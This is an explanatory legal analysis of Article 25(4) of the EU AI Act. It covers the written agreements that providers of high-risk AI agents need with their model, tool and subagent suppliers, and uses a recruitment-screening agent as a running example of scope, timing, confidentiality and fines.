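# Supplier agreements for tools and AI components in agent pipelines under Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act

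## What is an agent pipeline, and who answers for it under the AI Act?

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and a second regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it in July 2026. The Act prohibits some uses of AI and sets its heaviest remaining duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software for sorting job applications and AI that performs a safety function in a regulated product. Most of those duties fall on the provider, roughly the company that sells the system under its own name.

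That arrangement is simple when one company builds the whole product, but few companies build AI agents that way. An agent typically runs on another company's model and does much of its work through other companies' software. For high-risk systems, Article 25(4) of the Act requires the provider and those suppliers to agree in writing on what information and help the provider will get. How the rule applies to an agent depends on what the agent's parts are and who is legally responsible for the result.

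### How an agent pipeline works

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal through a series of steps, with a person approving few or none of them. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), an agent typically breaks a goal into sub-tasks, calls outside tools, changes things beyond itself (for example, by sending an email or writing to a database) and adjusts its plan based on the results. The paper treats tool calling as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own.

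An agent pipeline is an agent together with everything it calls to do a job. Its central component is the orchestrator, which is ordinary program code around a language model. When a user gives it a task, the orchestrator sends the model the task, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns text, which may be an answer or a structured request that names a tool and the values to pass to it. If it is a request, the orchestrator carries it out, adds the result to what the model has already received, and calls the model again. This repeats until the model's output contains no request, or until a person or a limit in the code stops it.

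Some requests go to subagents, which are agents with their own instructions and often their own model. Each subagent runs the same kind of loop on its part of the job, then returns a result. Other requests go to tool servers, software that offers an agent functions such as search, calendar access or a database query. A tool server need not contain any AI.

Many agents reach tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024. When an agent connects, it requests the server's list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and a specification of its inputs. The agent's code places those descriptions in the model's input. If the model's output selects a tool, the agent sends the server a call with the arguments, and the server returns a result, usually text or structured data. The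 call may therefore send personal data outside the agent, and the returned text can influence the model's next step. MCP sets the format of these messages but does not require the company that runs the server to disclose how a tool produces its results, how often it is wrong or what happens to the data afterwards. The company can also change a tool between runs.

### Models, systems and the Act's roles

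The Act does not define agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an undated answer on its AI Act help desk, gives the official view that agents are not a separate category and that the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model cover them. An agent will typically contain at least one general-purpose model, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many different products. It will also count as an AI system because it usually has some form of interface. The rules for models and systems therefore apply to agents, including the high-risk rules if the agent's use falls under them.

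Official work on agents seems to be at an early stage. The Commission calls its thinking on them "only preliminary". Nannini and colleagues quoted those words in April 2026, and they remain in a later version of the Commission's page, which includes the Digital Omnibus's postponed dates for high-risk systems. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that agents came up as a possible topic for future advice when the Act's Advisory Forum met on 16 November.

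Article 3 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the European Commission's help desk, defines an AI system broadly, as any machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and works out from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can affect its surroundings. Recital 97, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, treats models as essential components of AI systems but not as systems in themselves. A model becomes a system once further components, such as a user interface, are added. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) proposes a more technical distinction, in which a model consists of trained parameters and an architecture, and a system consists of the model plus everything else, including the interface that handles inputs and outputs. The paper starts from the premise that the boundary is ambiguous. It is ambiguous at the edges, but the main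 division in an agent pipeline is fairly clear. The language model accessed through the cloud is a model, and the orchestrator with its model, instructions and tools is a system.

When an agent runs on someone else's model, the Act therefore regulates the model and the agent separately, as Nannini and colleagues point out. The model falls under the chapter on general-purpose models, which places duties on the model's provider. The agent, if it is high-risk, falls under the chapter on high-risk systems, which places duties on the agent's provider. Complying with one chapter does not establish compliance with the other, as the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), an industry body for open agent standards, warns agent builders.

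Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, the country's main supervisor for the Act, draws on Article 3(3) to define a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and then, using its own name or brand, markets it or (in the case of a system) puts it into service. It does not matter whether anyone pays for it. The words "has one developed" mean that a company that commissions an agent from a software house and sells it under its own brand is the provider, even if it wrote none of the code.

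A deployer is an organisation or person using an AI system under its authority, other than for personal purposes. The Commission's guidelines on the Act's transparency rules, published in the Official Journal in November 2026, tie that status to responsibility for the decision to use the system and for how it is used. According to *Label Me This* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Jones Walker, this "does not necessarily require technical control". An employer that uses a hiring agent is still a deployer even if it cannot reprogram the agent.

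The Act calls these parties operators. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* lists them as providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. The list does not include a company that only supplies a component to a provider, but Article 25(4) covers such a company as a third party whose product the provider uses or builds in.

### What makes an agent high-risk

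Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use, not on how powerful its model is or how autonomous it is. AAIF gives the example of an agent that summarises documents. If a team connects it to hiring records and asks it to rank applicants, its classification can change even if the model stays the same.

Under Article 6 of the Act, an AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a product covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, if the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment. It can also have an intended purpose that matches a use in Annex III, and office agents that are high-risk will mostly qualify this way. Point 4(a) of Annex III covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, including those that filter applications or evaluate candidates.

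The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the fullest official reading of these provisions. The Commission explains that having a human make the final decision does not take a system out of the high-risk category, because human involvement does not change the system's purpose. Purpose means the use that the provider describes across its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A provider that advertises an agent for sorting CVs therefore cannot avoid the classification by excluding hiring in its terms of service. The draft's chapter on general principles also addresses systems marketed for almost any use. If the provider's materials do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

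Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt an Annex III system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or preparatory work, provided that it does not profile people. A provider could therefore divide a hiring agent into a parser, a scorer and a scheduler, and argue that each does something narrow. Under paragraph 75 of the European Commission's draft, AI systems that form part of a more complex one would count as a single system if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. The modules would then lose any exemptions they might have earned separately. The principle expressly extends to agentic systems that "coordinate and interact through linked actions", as long as those actions together serve a high-risk purpose. Under paragraph 76, procedural or preparatory functions can still be exempt if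 they are genuinely separable and do not feed outputs that materially influence an individual case.

If the draft stands, all this determines whether the assembled agent is high-risk. It does not make every module's maker a provider of the whole agent, and the Commission does not explain there how the makers should divide the work of compliance. According to a footnote in the draft, the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 to address that question.

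The classification guidelines still appear to be a draft. The Commission published them on 19 May 2026, and its summary page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, gives 23 July as the end of the consultation, with formal adoption to follow. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final text by the end of 2026. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) was still citing the draft on 12 November, and no adopted version seems to have appeared by early December. The text could still change. Borak (2026), in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*, reports that business groups have complained that the draft would cover too many systems, including general-purpose AI. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

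### A recruitment agent with five suppliers

For example, a company might sell employers an agent that screens job applicants. An employer uploads two hundred applications and asks for eight people to interview. The orchestrator uses a document parser to extract plain text from the files, then passes the text and the job requirements to a subagent that scores and ranks the applicants. It sends queries about the leading applicants to a web-search service, perhaps to check that a professional certificate exists. Throughout, it calls a general-purpose model to write summaries and choose the next step. After a recruiter approves the shortlist, the orchestrator calls a calendar tool server to find free times and book the interviews.

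| Part of the pipeline | How the company obtains it | What the company cannot readily see |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | Through a cloud host, which resells another company's model | Training data, and the reasons for changes between versions |
| CV-ranking subagent | From a specialist firm that runs it on its own servers | How it weighs a CV, and its error rates for different groups |
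| Calendar tool server | As a hosted service | What it logs, and who can read the logs |
| Web-search service | On standard terms, the same for every customer | Why one result appears above another |
| Document parser | As open-source software, which the company runs itself | The developers' own testing, if they did any |

Agents that screen CVs, rank candidates and schedule interviews are almost certainly high-risk. Nannini and colleagues place them squarely under point 4(a). The European Commission's first example of a high-risk system in the draft is a tool that scores and ranks candidates for recruiters who can override it.

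The company is the provider, because it developed the agent and sells it under its own name. The employer is the deployer. Under Article 25(1), the employer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on the agent, substantially modifies it, or repurposes a system that was not high-risk for a high-risk use. An employer that builds such an agent itself, without a vendor, is also a provider. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), a legal commentary on the draft, lists creating an agent to sift CVs as one of the ways an organisation becomes a provider.

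The suppliers' positions differ. The model's developer has duties as the provider of a general-purpose model. It has no contract with the company, which deals only with the cloud host, so it is an upstream supplier, meaning a supplier to the company's supplier. The firm behind the ranking subagent is probably the provider of a high-risk system in its own right, because it sells the subagent to rank candidates. The calendar server may involve no AI at all. The Commission accepts in the draft that converting file formats may be merely preparatory, but here the parser's text goes straight into the ranking. If the parser drops the second page of a CV, the applicant is ranked without that part of their record, so the parser is unlikely to count as separable under paragraph 76.

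From 2 December 2027, the company will have to meet the high-risk requirements for the agent as a whole. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists these as risk assessment, good-quality data, logging, detailed documentation, information for the deployer, human oversight, and adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The company can describe its own orchestrator on each of these points. It can also test the finished agent from the outside, for example by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex and comparing the scores.

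Suppose the women score lower. The cause might be the data behind the ranking subagent, a change that the model's developer made last month, or the parser mishandling the way applicants present career breaks. With access only to its own code and logs, the company could show that the agent has a fault but might be unable to explain it or say with confidence that a repair will last. AAIF argues that agent builders in general need enough information from model and tool providers to test the full system. Here, the cloud host, the model's developer and the ranking firm hold much of that information. The company has the parser's source code and can run whatever tests it likes on it, but there may be no supplier to answer its questions.

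## What does Article 25(4) require, from when, and with what penalties?

To meet its requirements, the company selling the recruitment agent depends partly on what its suppliers know, and Article 25(4) is the Act's main means of getting it that knowledge. The current text, which the European Commission reproduces in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk AI system and any third party whose AI system, model, tool, service, component or process is part of it. The agreement must specify the help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Some free and open-source tools are exempt, and a second subparagraph allows the AI Office to recommend model contract terms.

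The Act defines almost none of the key words, and the Commission is still preparing its guidelines on Article 25. The main official aid to interpretation is recital 88, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Recital 88*. Recitals explain the purpose of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret unclear provisions, but they cannot create duties that the articles do not contain.

### The wording, phrase by phrase

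The duty applies to both the provider and the third party, because they are the joint subject of "shall". The calendar company therefore cannot leave the agreement to its customer, and the recruitment company cannot defend itself by saying that nobody offered it one. The text does not specify who must send the first draft, how long the parties may negotiate or what happens if they fail to agree. It contains no default terms or dispute procedure. The employer that uses the agent is not a party to the agreement unless it has become a provider itself.

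Article 25(4) requires a "written agreement", so an oral understanding is not enough. Relying only on a supplier's public documentation is probably not enough either, because the supplier could change it without anyone's consent. Otherwise the parties seem free to choose the form, whether a separate contract, an annex to an existing one or a few clauses within it. Article 25(4) sets no deadline for signing, but a provider that has to comply before it sells the system will need its suppliers' help before then.

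An Article 25(4) agreement does not appear to let the provider transfer its legal responsibility to the supplier. Article 25(1)(a) expressly allows contracts to allocate duties differently when one company puts its name on another's high-risk system, but paragraph 4 has no such wording. The recruitment company can have the ranking firm run bias tests, but it would still answer to the authorities if the tests were poor.

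The supplier's help must be "necessary". The most detailed commentary on this requirement is Schnurr (2026), *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, an issue paper for the think tank CERRE. (Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the series, although Schnurr writes in a personal capacity.) He argues that the duty covers a request only if the provider needs the answer for a specific obligation under the Act. At a minimum, in his view, the supplier must hand over any information that is relevant to compliance and that the provider cannot reasonably find out for itself. Beyond that, he suggests looking at how much the component influences the risks of the whole system. On that test, the recruitment company could ask a great deal about the ranking subagent, which largely decides who gets an interview, and much less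 about the calendar server.

These benchmarks are sensible, but they are Schnurr's proposals and do not appear in the Act. He wants regulators to clarify which requests a supplier may refuse and when it may ask the provider to justify a request. He worries that suppliers with many customers could be overwhelmed by speculative questions, which would also delay answers to legitimate ones.

The parties must specify "information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance". Information and technical access are fairly plain terms, but "capabilities" is harder to interpret. It probably refers to functions that the provider needs, such as a way to export logs or a test mode that books no real meetings, since "information" would already cover facts about what a component can do. "Other assistance" is open-ended and would cover, for example, an engineer's time during an investigation. Article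 25(2), on systems that another company turns into high-risk ones, now includes a short list of what the original provider must hand over, but paragraph 4 has no such list.

The help must also be "based on the generally acknowledged state of the art". Schnurr treats this as a limit on the duty, so a supplier may decline a request that demands more than the state of the art supports. If no accepted method exists for tracing one applicant's score back to particular training examples, the ranking firm would not have to promise such a trace. The words "generally acknowledged" also seem to exclude techniques that only one laboratory uses. The requirement probably also sets a minimum. Comparing error rates between groups is a well-established test, so a firm that sells a ranking tool could not easily argue that such results are beyond the state of the art. It is less certain whether the firm must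 run the test if it has never done so.

Finally, the help has to enable the provider to "fully comply with the obligations set out in this Regulation". That covers the whole Act, including the provider's duties after the sale to monitor its systems in use, keep the logs under its control and report serious incidents. Schnurr points out that Article 73 requires a provider to investigate a serious incident and cooperate with the authorities, but places no matching duty on other companies in the chain. A supplier therefore has to help with the investigation only as far as Article 25(4) requires it. The phrase does not cover duties under other laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation, even if the same facts would often serve both purposes.

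### A duty to help, or a duty to write down what help will be given?

Read literally, the verb "specify" in paragraph 4 requires the parties to produce a document, and contract law governs what happens after they sign it. If the calendar company promised to disclose its logging practices and then ignored every email, it would have broken its contract but not the Act. Article 25(2) supports this reading because it uses different verbs, under which the original provider "shall make available" information and "provide" access and assistance. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced the text of both provisions in the same amendment and kept this difference, so it is less likely to be accidental.

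There are also good arguments that suppliers must deliver the help. Under recital 88, they "should provide by written agreement this provider with the necessary information", along with the other kinds of assistance. The paragraph is also meant to enable the provider to comply, and listing the help in an agreement does not achieve that if the supplier never delivers it. Schnurr describes Article 25(4) as requiring the supplier to provide the help, and he concludes from its mandatory wording that a supplier within its scope and the provider cannot agree to waive it. They can still decide how to cooperate, as long as the result enables the provider to comply.

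Other descriptions of the article are less helpful on this point. In its client alert *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm A&O Shearman says the amended text "imposes structured contractual and operational cooperation". "Operational" suggests more than paperwork, but the firm is describing Article 25 as a whole and goes straight on to the situation that paragraph 2 covers. The Commission's summary on the AI Act Service Desk says providers and suppliers "must agree on sharing" what is needed, which could support either reading, and the Commission labels its summaries as not legally binding.

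The text better supports the literal reading, but even on that reading the parties must specify the *necessary* help. A one-page agreement in which the ranking firm promises to answer reasonable questions "where possible" would probably breach paragraph 4 on either reading, because it does not specify what the recruitment company needs. The two readings lead to different results only when an adequate agreement exists and the supplier fails to honour it. An authority that wanted to fine the supplier in that case would have to rely heavily on a recital. The provider's claim for breach of contract would be much more straightforward, which is a reason to put deadlines and remedies in the agreement.

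### What changed in July 2026

The Digital Omnibus changed the duty in paragraph 4 only by adding "AI model" to the list of things a third party might supply. During the negotiations, the news service MLex reported in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* that parliamentary officials had provisionally agreed to extend the cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose AI models and to make breaches subject to penalties.

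"Extend" may be too strong for general-purpose models. The open-source exemption already excluded them, which would have been pointless if paragraph 4 did not cover them. Schnurr, writing before the amendment became law, also read "components" as including models. The new wording removes the doubt and goes further than MLex's description, because it refers to any AI model, not only general-purpose ones. If the recruitment company licensed a small model trained only to score CVs and built its own software around it, the new wording would expressly make the model's developer a supplier.

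In the Omnibus's recitals, the European Parliament and Council did not explain the change. They also left the subparagraph on model contract terms unchanged, so its list of supplied items still does not mention AI models.

### Trade secrets

Suppliers may well consider the most useful information confidential. Schnurr gives source code, internal documentation and model weights as examples, and notes that suppliers may also want to keep performance figures from competitors. The recruitment company will probably need some of those figures to show that its agent is accurate enough.

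Article 25(5) protects intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, but it refers only to "Paragraphs 2 and 3", not to paragraph 4. The omission looks like a drafting error, since paragraph 3 determines when a product manufacturer counts as the provider and does not require anyone to share anything. However, the legislators amended paragraphs 2 and 4 in 2026 and did not correct the reference.

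Suppliers can probably still invoke confidentiality under paragraph 4, though a provider might argue otherwise. Under Recital 88, suppliers should give the necessary help "without compromising their own intellectual property rights or trade secrets", and the general law on trade secrets and copyright applies whether or not Article 25 mentions it. However, a recital gives suppliers weaker protection than an article would. If a provider could not comply without a particular piece of confidential information, the recital would not clearly determine which interest prevails.

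The parties can usually avoid the conflict by choosing how to share the information. The ranking firm could disclose test results under a confidentiality clause. For more sensitive material, Schnurr suggests having an independent third party check it and report to the provider, or sending it to a regulator instead. He acknowledges that Article 25(4) provides no separate legal basis for either route, because the supplier owes its help to the provider. The parties could arrange the independent check by contract. Sending the information only to a regulator would depart further from the duty to help the provider, and Schnurr thinks it would need official guidance on when it satisfies that duty.

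### When the duty starts

The Digital Omnibus, which the European Parliament and Council published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 25. The general date had been 2 August 2026. Article 25 will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of their role in a product covered by Annex I.

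The European Parliament and Council attribute the delay to late technical standards and to member states being slow to set up their authorities. The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on its own confirmation that the standards were ready. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, both Parliament and Council rejected this in favour of fixed dates. If the standards are late again, the duty will still start on schedule unless the legislators amend the law again.

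The date depends on the customer's system, not on what the supplier sells. A calendar company that serves both the recruitment agent and an agent that forms part of a medical device would need an agreement with the recruitment company by December 2027 and with the device maker by August 2028. The duty towards the device maker could also be narrower. The new Article 2(13) allows the Commission to limit several obligations for Annex I products, including those in Article 25, where the sector's own safety law gives at least equivalent protection. The Commission has to adopt the detailed rules by 2 August 2027.

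#### Systems already on the market

Under Article 111(2), if a high-risk system is on the market or in service before the relevant date, the Act applies to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly on or after that date. According to recital 39 of the Omnibus, a company that has lawfully sold one unit of a type and model before that date can go on selling others afterwards, as long as the design stays the same.

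If the recruitment company signs its first customer in October 2027, it could apparently keep selling the same agent in 2028 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Its suppliers would then have no compliance to support, so the duty to make agreements should not apply either, although Article 111(2) mentions only operators.

This relief may not last long for an agent. Recital 177 of the original Act treats a "significant change" as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification". As reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the definition of "substantial modification" covers a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A system from before the deadline may never have had such an assessment, so its provider may have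 no list of planned changes to rely on. Replacing the ranking subagent with a competitor's would probably count as a significant change.

The effect is less clear when a supplier updates a component on its own servers. The recruitment company's agent may then rank people differently even though the company has not redesigned anything, and Article 111(2) does not specify who has to make the change. A company that wants to rely on the relief therefore needs to know when its suppliers alter their products, even before Article 25(4) obliges them to disclose this.

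Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must take the necessary steps to comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. If the recruitment company sells its agent to a ministry, it will need agreements with its suppliers by that date at the latest.

#### Machinery

Article 25(4) is likely not to cover AI agents in machinery, such as an agent that stops a factory robot when a worker comes too close. The Digital Omnibus moved the EU's Machinery Regulation from Section A of Annex I to Section B. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly to high-risk systems related to Section B products, and Article 25 is not one of them.

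The Commission must add corresponding AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council specified that these must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring and serious incidents, but they did not list Article 25. The maker of the robot's agent will therefore need much of the same information from its suppliers as the recruitment company does, but may have no equivalent right under EU law to a written agreement about it.

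### How large the fines can be

Article 99(4) lists the duties whose breach can lead to the Act's second-highest tier of fines. It included nothing from Article 25 until July 2026, when the Digital Omnibus added point (da), which covers "obligations of providers and operators pursuant to Article 25(2) and (4)". The maximum fine is €15 million or, for a business, 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

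For small and medium-sized enterprises, the maximum fine is the *lower* of the two figures. The Omnibus extended this rule to small mid-cap enterprises, the size class just above them.

| Supplier or provider | Annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small or medium-sized enterprise | €20 million | €0.6 million | €0.6 million |
| Small mid-cap enterprise | €100 million | €3 million | €3 million |
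| Larger company | €300 million | €9 million | €15 million |
| Larger company | €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million |

These are maximum amounts, and the authorities must set each fine according to the circumstances, which under Article 99(7) include the seriousness of the breach, whether it was intentional or negligent, and how far the operator was responsible. A provider that repeatedly asked for an agreement and kept the refusals on file should be in a better position than one that never asked.

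Member states set the detailed rules on penalties, and their authorities will enforce them in most cases. The penalty article has applied since 2 August 2025, according to *Chapter XII*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's reproduction of the provisions, but nobody can be penalised for breaching Article 25(4) before the duty itself applies.

### Can a supplier of ordinary software be fined?

Point (da) refers to "providers and operators", but Article 25(4) places its duty on "the third party", and the two groups differ. The Act's list of operators, in Article 3(8), leaves out companies that only supply components, so a supplier is an operator only if it also fits one of the listed roles. The most likely role is provider, which requires the supplier to have an AI system or a general-purpose AI model of its own.

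The ranking firm is an operator because its subagent is an AI system. The developer of the general-purpose model is also an operator. The calendar company is probably not one if its server only reads and writes appointments. The developer of a small model that only scores CVs is probably not one either, if it supplies the model without the software that would make it an AI system. The Omnibus extended Article 25(4) to such developers by inserting "AI model", but the new fine does not clearly apply to them.

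It is also unclear whether resellers can be fined. The definition of a distributor covers companies that make an AI *system* available, so a cloud host that only resells another company's model may not qualify. Many cloud hosts are providers of other AI products, but it would be odd if that determined whether they can be fined over a model they resell.

Article 99(1) leaves the same gap, because it requires member states to lay down penalties for any infringement of the Act "by operators", and the same definition of that term applies. Article 2(1), which lists those to whom the Act applies, does not mention component suppliers either. That omission should not be read to mean that the calendar company has no duty under the Act, because Article 25(4) addresses third-party suppliers of tools and services directly and would lose much of its effect if it bound only those that were already operators.

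The argument for allowing a fine starts from the purpose of the amendment. The legislators wanted to be able to penalise breaches of paragraph 4, and suppliers bear half of that paragraph's duty. Every provider is already an operator, so the words "and operators" must be there to cover someone else, most obviously suppliers. But the words have some effect even on the strict definition, because a distributor that supplies another company's subagent, for example, is an operator without being a provider.

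On the present text, a supplier whose only role is to provide a non-AI tool probably cannot be fined under point (da). The definition of "operator" applies throughout the Act and leaves such suppliers out, and EU law requires a clear legal basis for a penalty. A member state might try to create its own penalty for them, relying on its general duty to enforce EU law effectively, but Article 99 does not require it to.

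Commentators do not seem to have addressed the problem. Cuatrecasas, for instance, discusses the lower cap for small mid-cap enterprises but not the new fine for breaches of Article 25, and the Omnibus's recitals do not cover that fine either. The Commission could address the problem in its guidelines on Article 25, but guidelines cannot extend a fine to companies that the Act does not cover.

The provider carries most of the risk. If the calendar company refuses to sign, the recruitment company could in principle be fined for lacking an agreement it cannot conclude alone, while the calendar company might not be fined at all. The recruitment company's realistic options would be to persuade the calendar company on commercial grounds or to find another supplier.

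### When the AI Office imposes the fine

The new Article 75(1) makes the AI Office, instead of the national authorities, exclusively responsible for enforcing the rules on two groups of AI systems. The first is systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's provider or another company in the same corporate group. The second is systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act.

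National authorities still supervise some systems built on a company's own model: those related to Annex I products, those used in critical infrastructure or the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. Recruitment is not among these exceptions, so if an AI laboratory sold a hiring agent based on its own model, the AI Office would supervise it. The recruitment company uses somebody else's model, so it would normally deal with a national authority.

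Where the AI Office is responsible, Article 75c lets it impose the same level of fine for infringing any applicable provision, including those that Article 99(4) does not list. It can also impose periodic payments to force a company to cooperate with an investigation or correct a breach. These can reach 5% of the company's average daily income or worldwide annual turnover, for each day of delay.

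The AI Office's power under Article 75c is broad, but it does not solve the problem with suppliers. It covers the provider of the system, and a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same group. An independent calendar company that supplied the laboratory's hiring agent would be neither the provider nor such a deployer.

It is also unclear who would act against the developer of the general-purpose model if it refused to help the recruitment company, and the Omnibus does not resolve the question. The agent is outside Article 75(1), which suggests that a national authority would act. However, according to recital 31 of the Omnibus, the Commission has exclusive competence over general-purpose models under Article 88. Article 25(4) is not in the chapter on those models, so a national authority could argue that enforcing it means supervising the supply of a high-risk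 system, not the model.

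## Which tool and subagent suppliers are covered?

Before an authority can enforce Article 25(4) against a company, it has to show that the company is a supplier. The Act does not define the term, but the current text of paragraph 4, which the AI Act Service Desk reproduces, amounts to a test in four steps:

1. Is the finished system high-risk, and who is its provider?
2. Does the item come from a third party?
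3. Is the item an AI system, AI model, tool, service, component or process?
4. Is it "used or integrated" in the high-risk system?

If an item passes all four steps, its supplier and the provider need a written agreement unless the open-source exemption applies. A separate dispute is whether the duty binds a supplier that has no contract with the provider or that has ruled out high-risk use.

### The customer's system comes first

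Coverage depends on whether the customer's system is high-risk, not on how risky the supplier's own product is. The AI Act Service Desk gives the example of a system that only proposes interview times and sends reminders. This system is exempt from high-risk classification as a narrow procedural task because it plays no part in selecting candidates. If a company sold only this scheduler, its calendar and email suppliers would not need an Article 25(4) agreement with it. If the recruitment company built the same scheduler into its agent, the scheduler's vendor would become a supplier to a high-risk system, even though the scheduler is exempt when sold alone.

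A provider might try to keep some suppliers outside Article 25(4) by dividing its product. The European Commission accepts in its draft guidelines that an AI component can fall outside the high-risk classification if it is genuinely separable, goes into service independently and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose. The law firm Freshfields calls this a "limited carve-out". The recruitment company could sell interview booking as a separate product that starts work only after a recruiter has approved the shortlist. It could then argue that the calendar server is used only in the booking product, not in the high-risk one. The argument would be weak for the system in the example, where one orchestrator both runs the ranking and books the interviews.

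The first step also identifies the company that the suppliers must help. This is normally the company that built the agent, but if Article 25(1) makes another company the provider, the suppliers need their agreements with that company.

### Third parties and sister companies

The Act does not define "third party" either. The term most naturally means anyone other than the provider. A freelance developer who sells the recruitment company a module is a third party, but a team inside the company is not, because a company cannot make a contract with itself.

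A sister company (another company in the same corporate group) is probably a third party too, because it is a separate legal person and the Act attaches the provider's duties to persons and bodies, not to groups. Recital 31 of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* supports this reading. When describing the AI Office's powers, it distinguishes cases where the system and model come from "the same provider" from cases where their providers "form part of the same undertaking", a term that in EU law can include several companies. The legislators therefore had a term for corporate groups and did not use it in paragraph 4.

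A provider often has little need for a statutory right to information from its own group, but sometimes it does need one. If the ranking subagent came from a sister company in another country, the recruitment company might have no authority over that company's engineers or release schedule. Signing an agreement within the group is safer and takes little effort.

A supplier's product usually remains a third party's product after another company adapts it. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) describes the Commission's rule of thumb for general-purpose models, under which a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version if the extra training uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Few agent builders will come close to that threshold. Even one that exceeded it would still be using a model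 supplied by someone else, so the original developer would seem to remain within Article 25(4).

### The six kinds of supply

The list in paragraph 4 is broad, and it rarely matters which label fits best. A hosted calendar server could be a tool or a service, but the same rule applies to both. A tool or service also does not have to contain any AI. Schnurr observes that the companies connected to a high-risk system will include some that "may not even be directly concerned with AI technology".

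The list does not mention data. If the agent queries a salary database as it works, the database is a service. A set of old CVs that the recruitment company buys once to fine-tune a model is harder to place. "Component" is the closest label, although the finished product does not contain the CVs. Schnurr counts fine-tuning datasets among the inputs that can affect a system's risks, which is a good reason to include them. Still, the text is less clear about data than about software.

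### How far "used" extends

A document parser that the recruitment company installs in its own code is integrated. The agent also uses a calendar server that runs on another company's machines, which is not integrated in any ordinary sense. If "used" covered only embedded software, it would add nothing to "integrated", so hosted tools are the clearest example of tools that a system uses without integrating them.

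The limits of "used" are harder to define. An agent that emails interview invitations relies on a mail delivery service, a domain name service and several network operators, all of which provide services in the everyday sense. Schnurr warns that requirements meant for high-risk systems could spread into the general market for digital services.

The wording sets some limits. Paragraph 4 refers to things used *in* a high-risk system, while its second subparagraph, on model terms, refers to things used *for* one. The word processor the company's engineers use for documentation is probably outside paragraph 4, because it plays no part in the agent. A testing service is a less certain case, since recital 88 mentions testing and evaluation among the purposes of supplied products. Because the same recital refers to inputs "incorporated by the provider into the AI system", Schnurr suggests that the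 duty may depend on the provider actively and directly building the input in. On that view, the network operators would fall outside, because the company never chose them as parts of its agent.

The word "necessary" also limits what the agreement must contain. Even if a mail delivery service is a supplier, the recruitment company needs very little from it to comply with the Act. One could therefore read "used" broadly and require less detailed agreements for less important services. This fits the text better than a narrow reading of "used", but it would leave many ordinary web companies formally obliged to sign an agreement. A sensible test, though not one found in the Act, would cover a service only if a fault or change in it could affect how the agent treats an applicant, or if the provider needs it to meet a specific requirement such as logging.

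Meyers and colleagues asked the AI Office to clarify what suppliers must do, so that uncertainty would not deter companies from offering useful inputs. (Amazon and Microsoft, which both run large cloud businesses, were among the organisations that supported or contributed to their project.)

The table applies the test to eight kinds of supplier. It assumes that the finished agent is high-risk.

| Supplier | Closest label in paragraph 4 | Does paragraph 4 apply? |
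|---|---|---|
| Vendor of a subagent | AI system | Yes, and Article 25(2) may apply as well |
| Model developer selling access through its own API | AI model | Yes, expressly since July 2026 |
| Host of a tool server with no AI in it | Tool or service | Yes, if the provider built the agent to call it |
| Web-search API | Service | Probably, but this is disputed territory |
| Cloud host | Service, and AI model if it resells one | Yes for access to models; probably for plain computing and storage |
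| Developer of an orchestration library | Component | Yes under a commercial licence; an open-source library may be exempt |
| Sister company | Depends on what it supplies | Probably |
| Supplier of a tool that the deployer connects | Tool or service | Probably not, unless the provider offered the connection |

#### Web search

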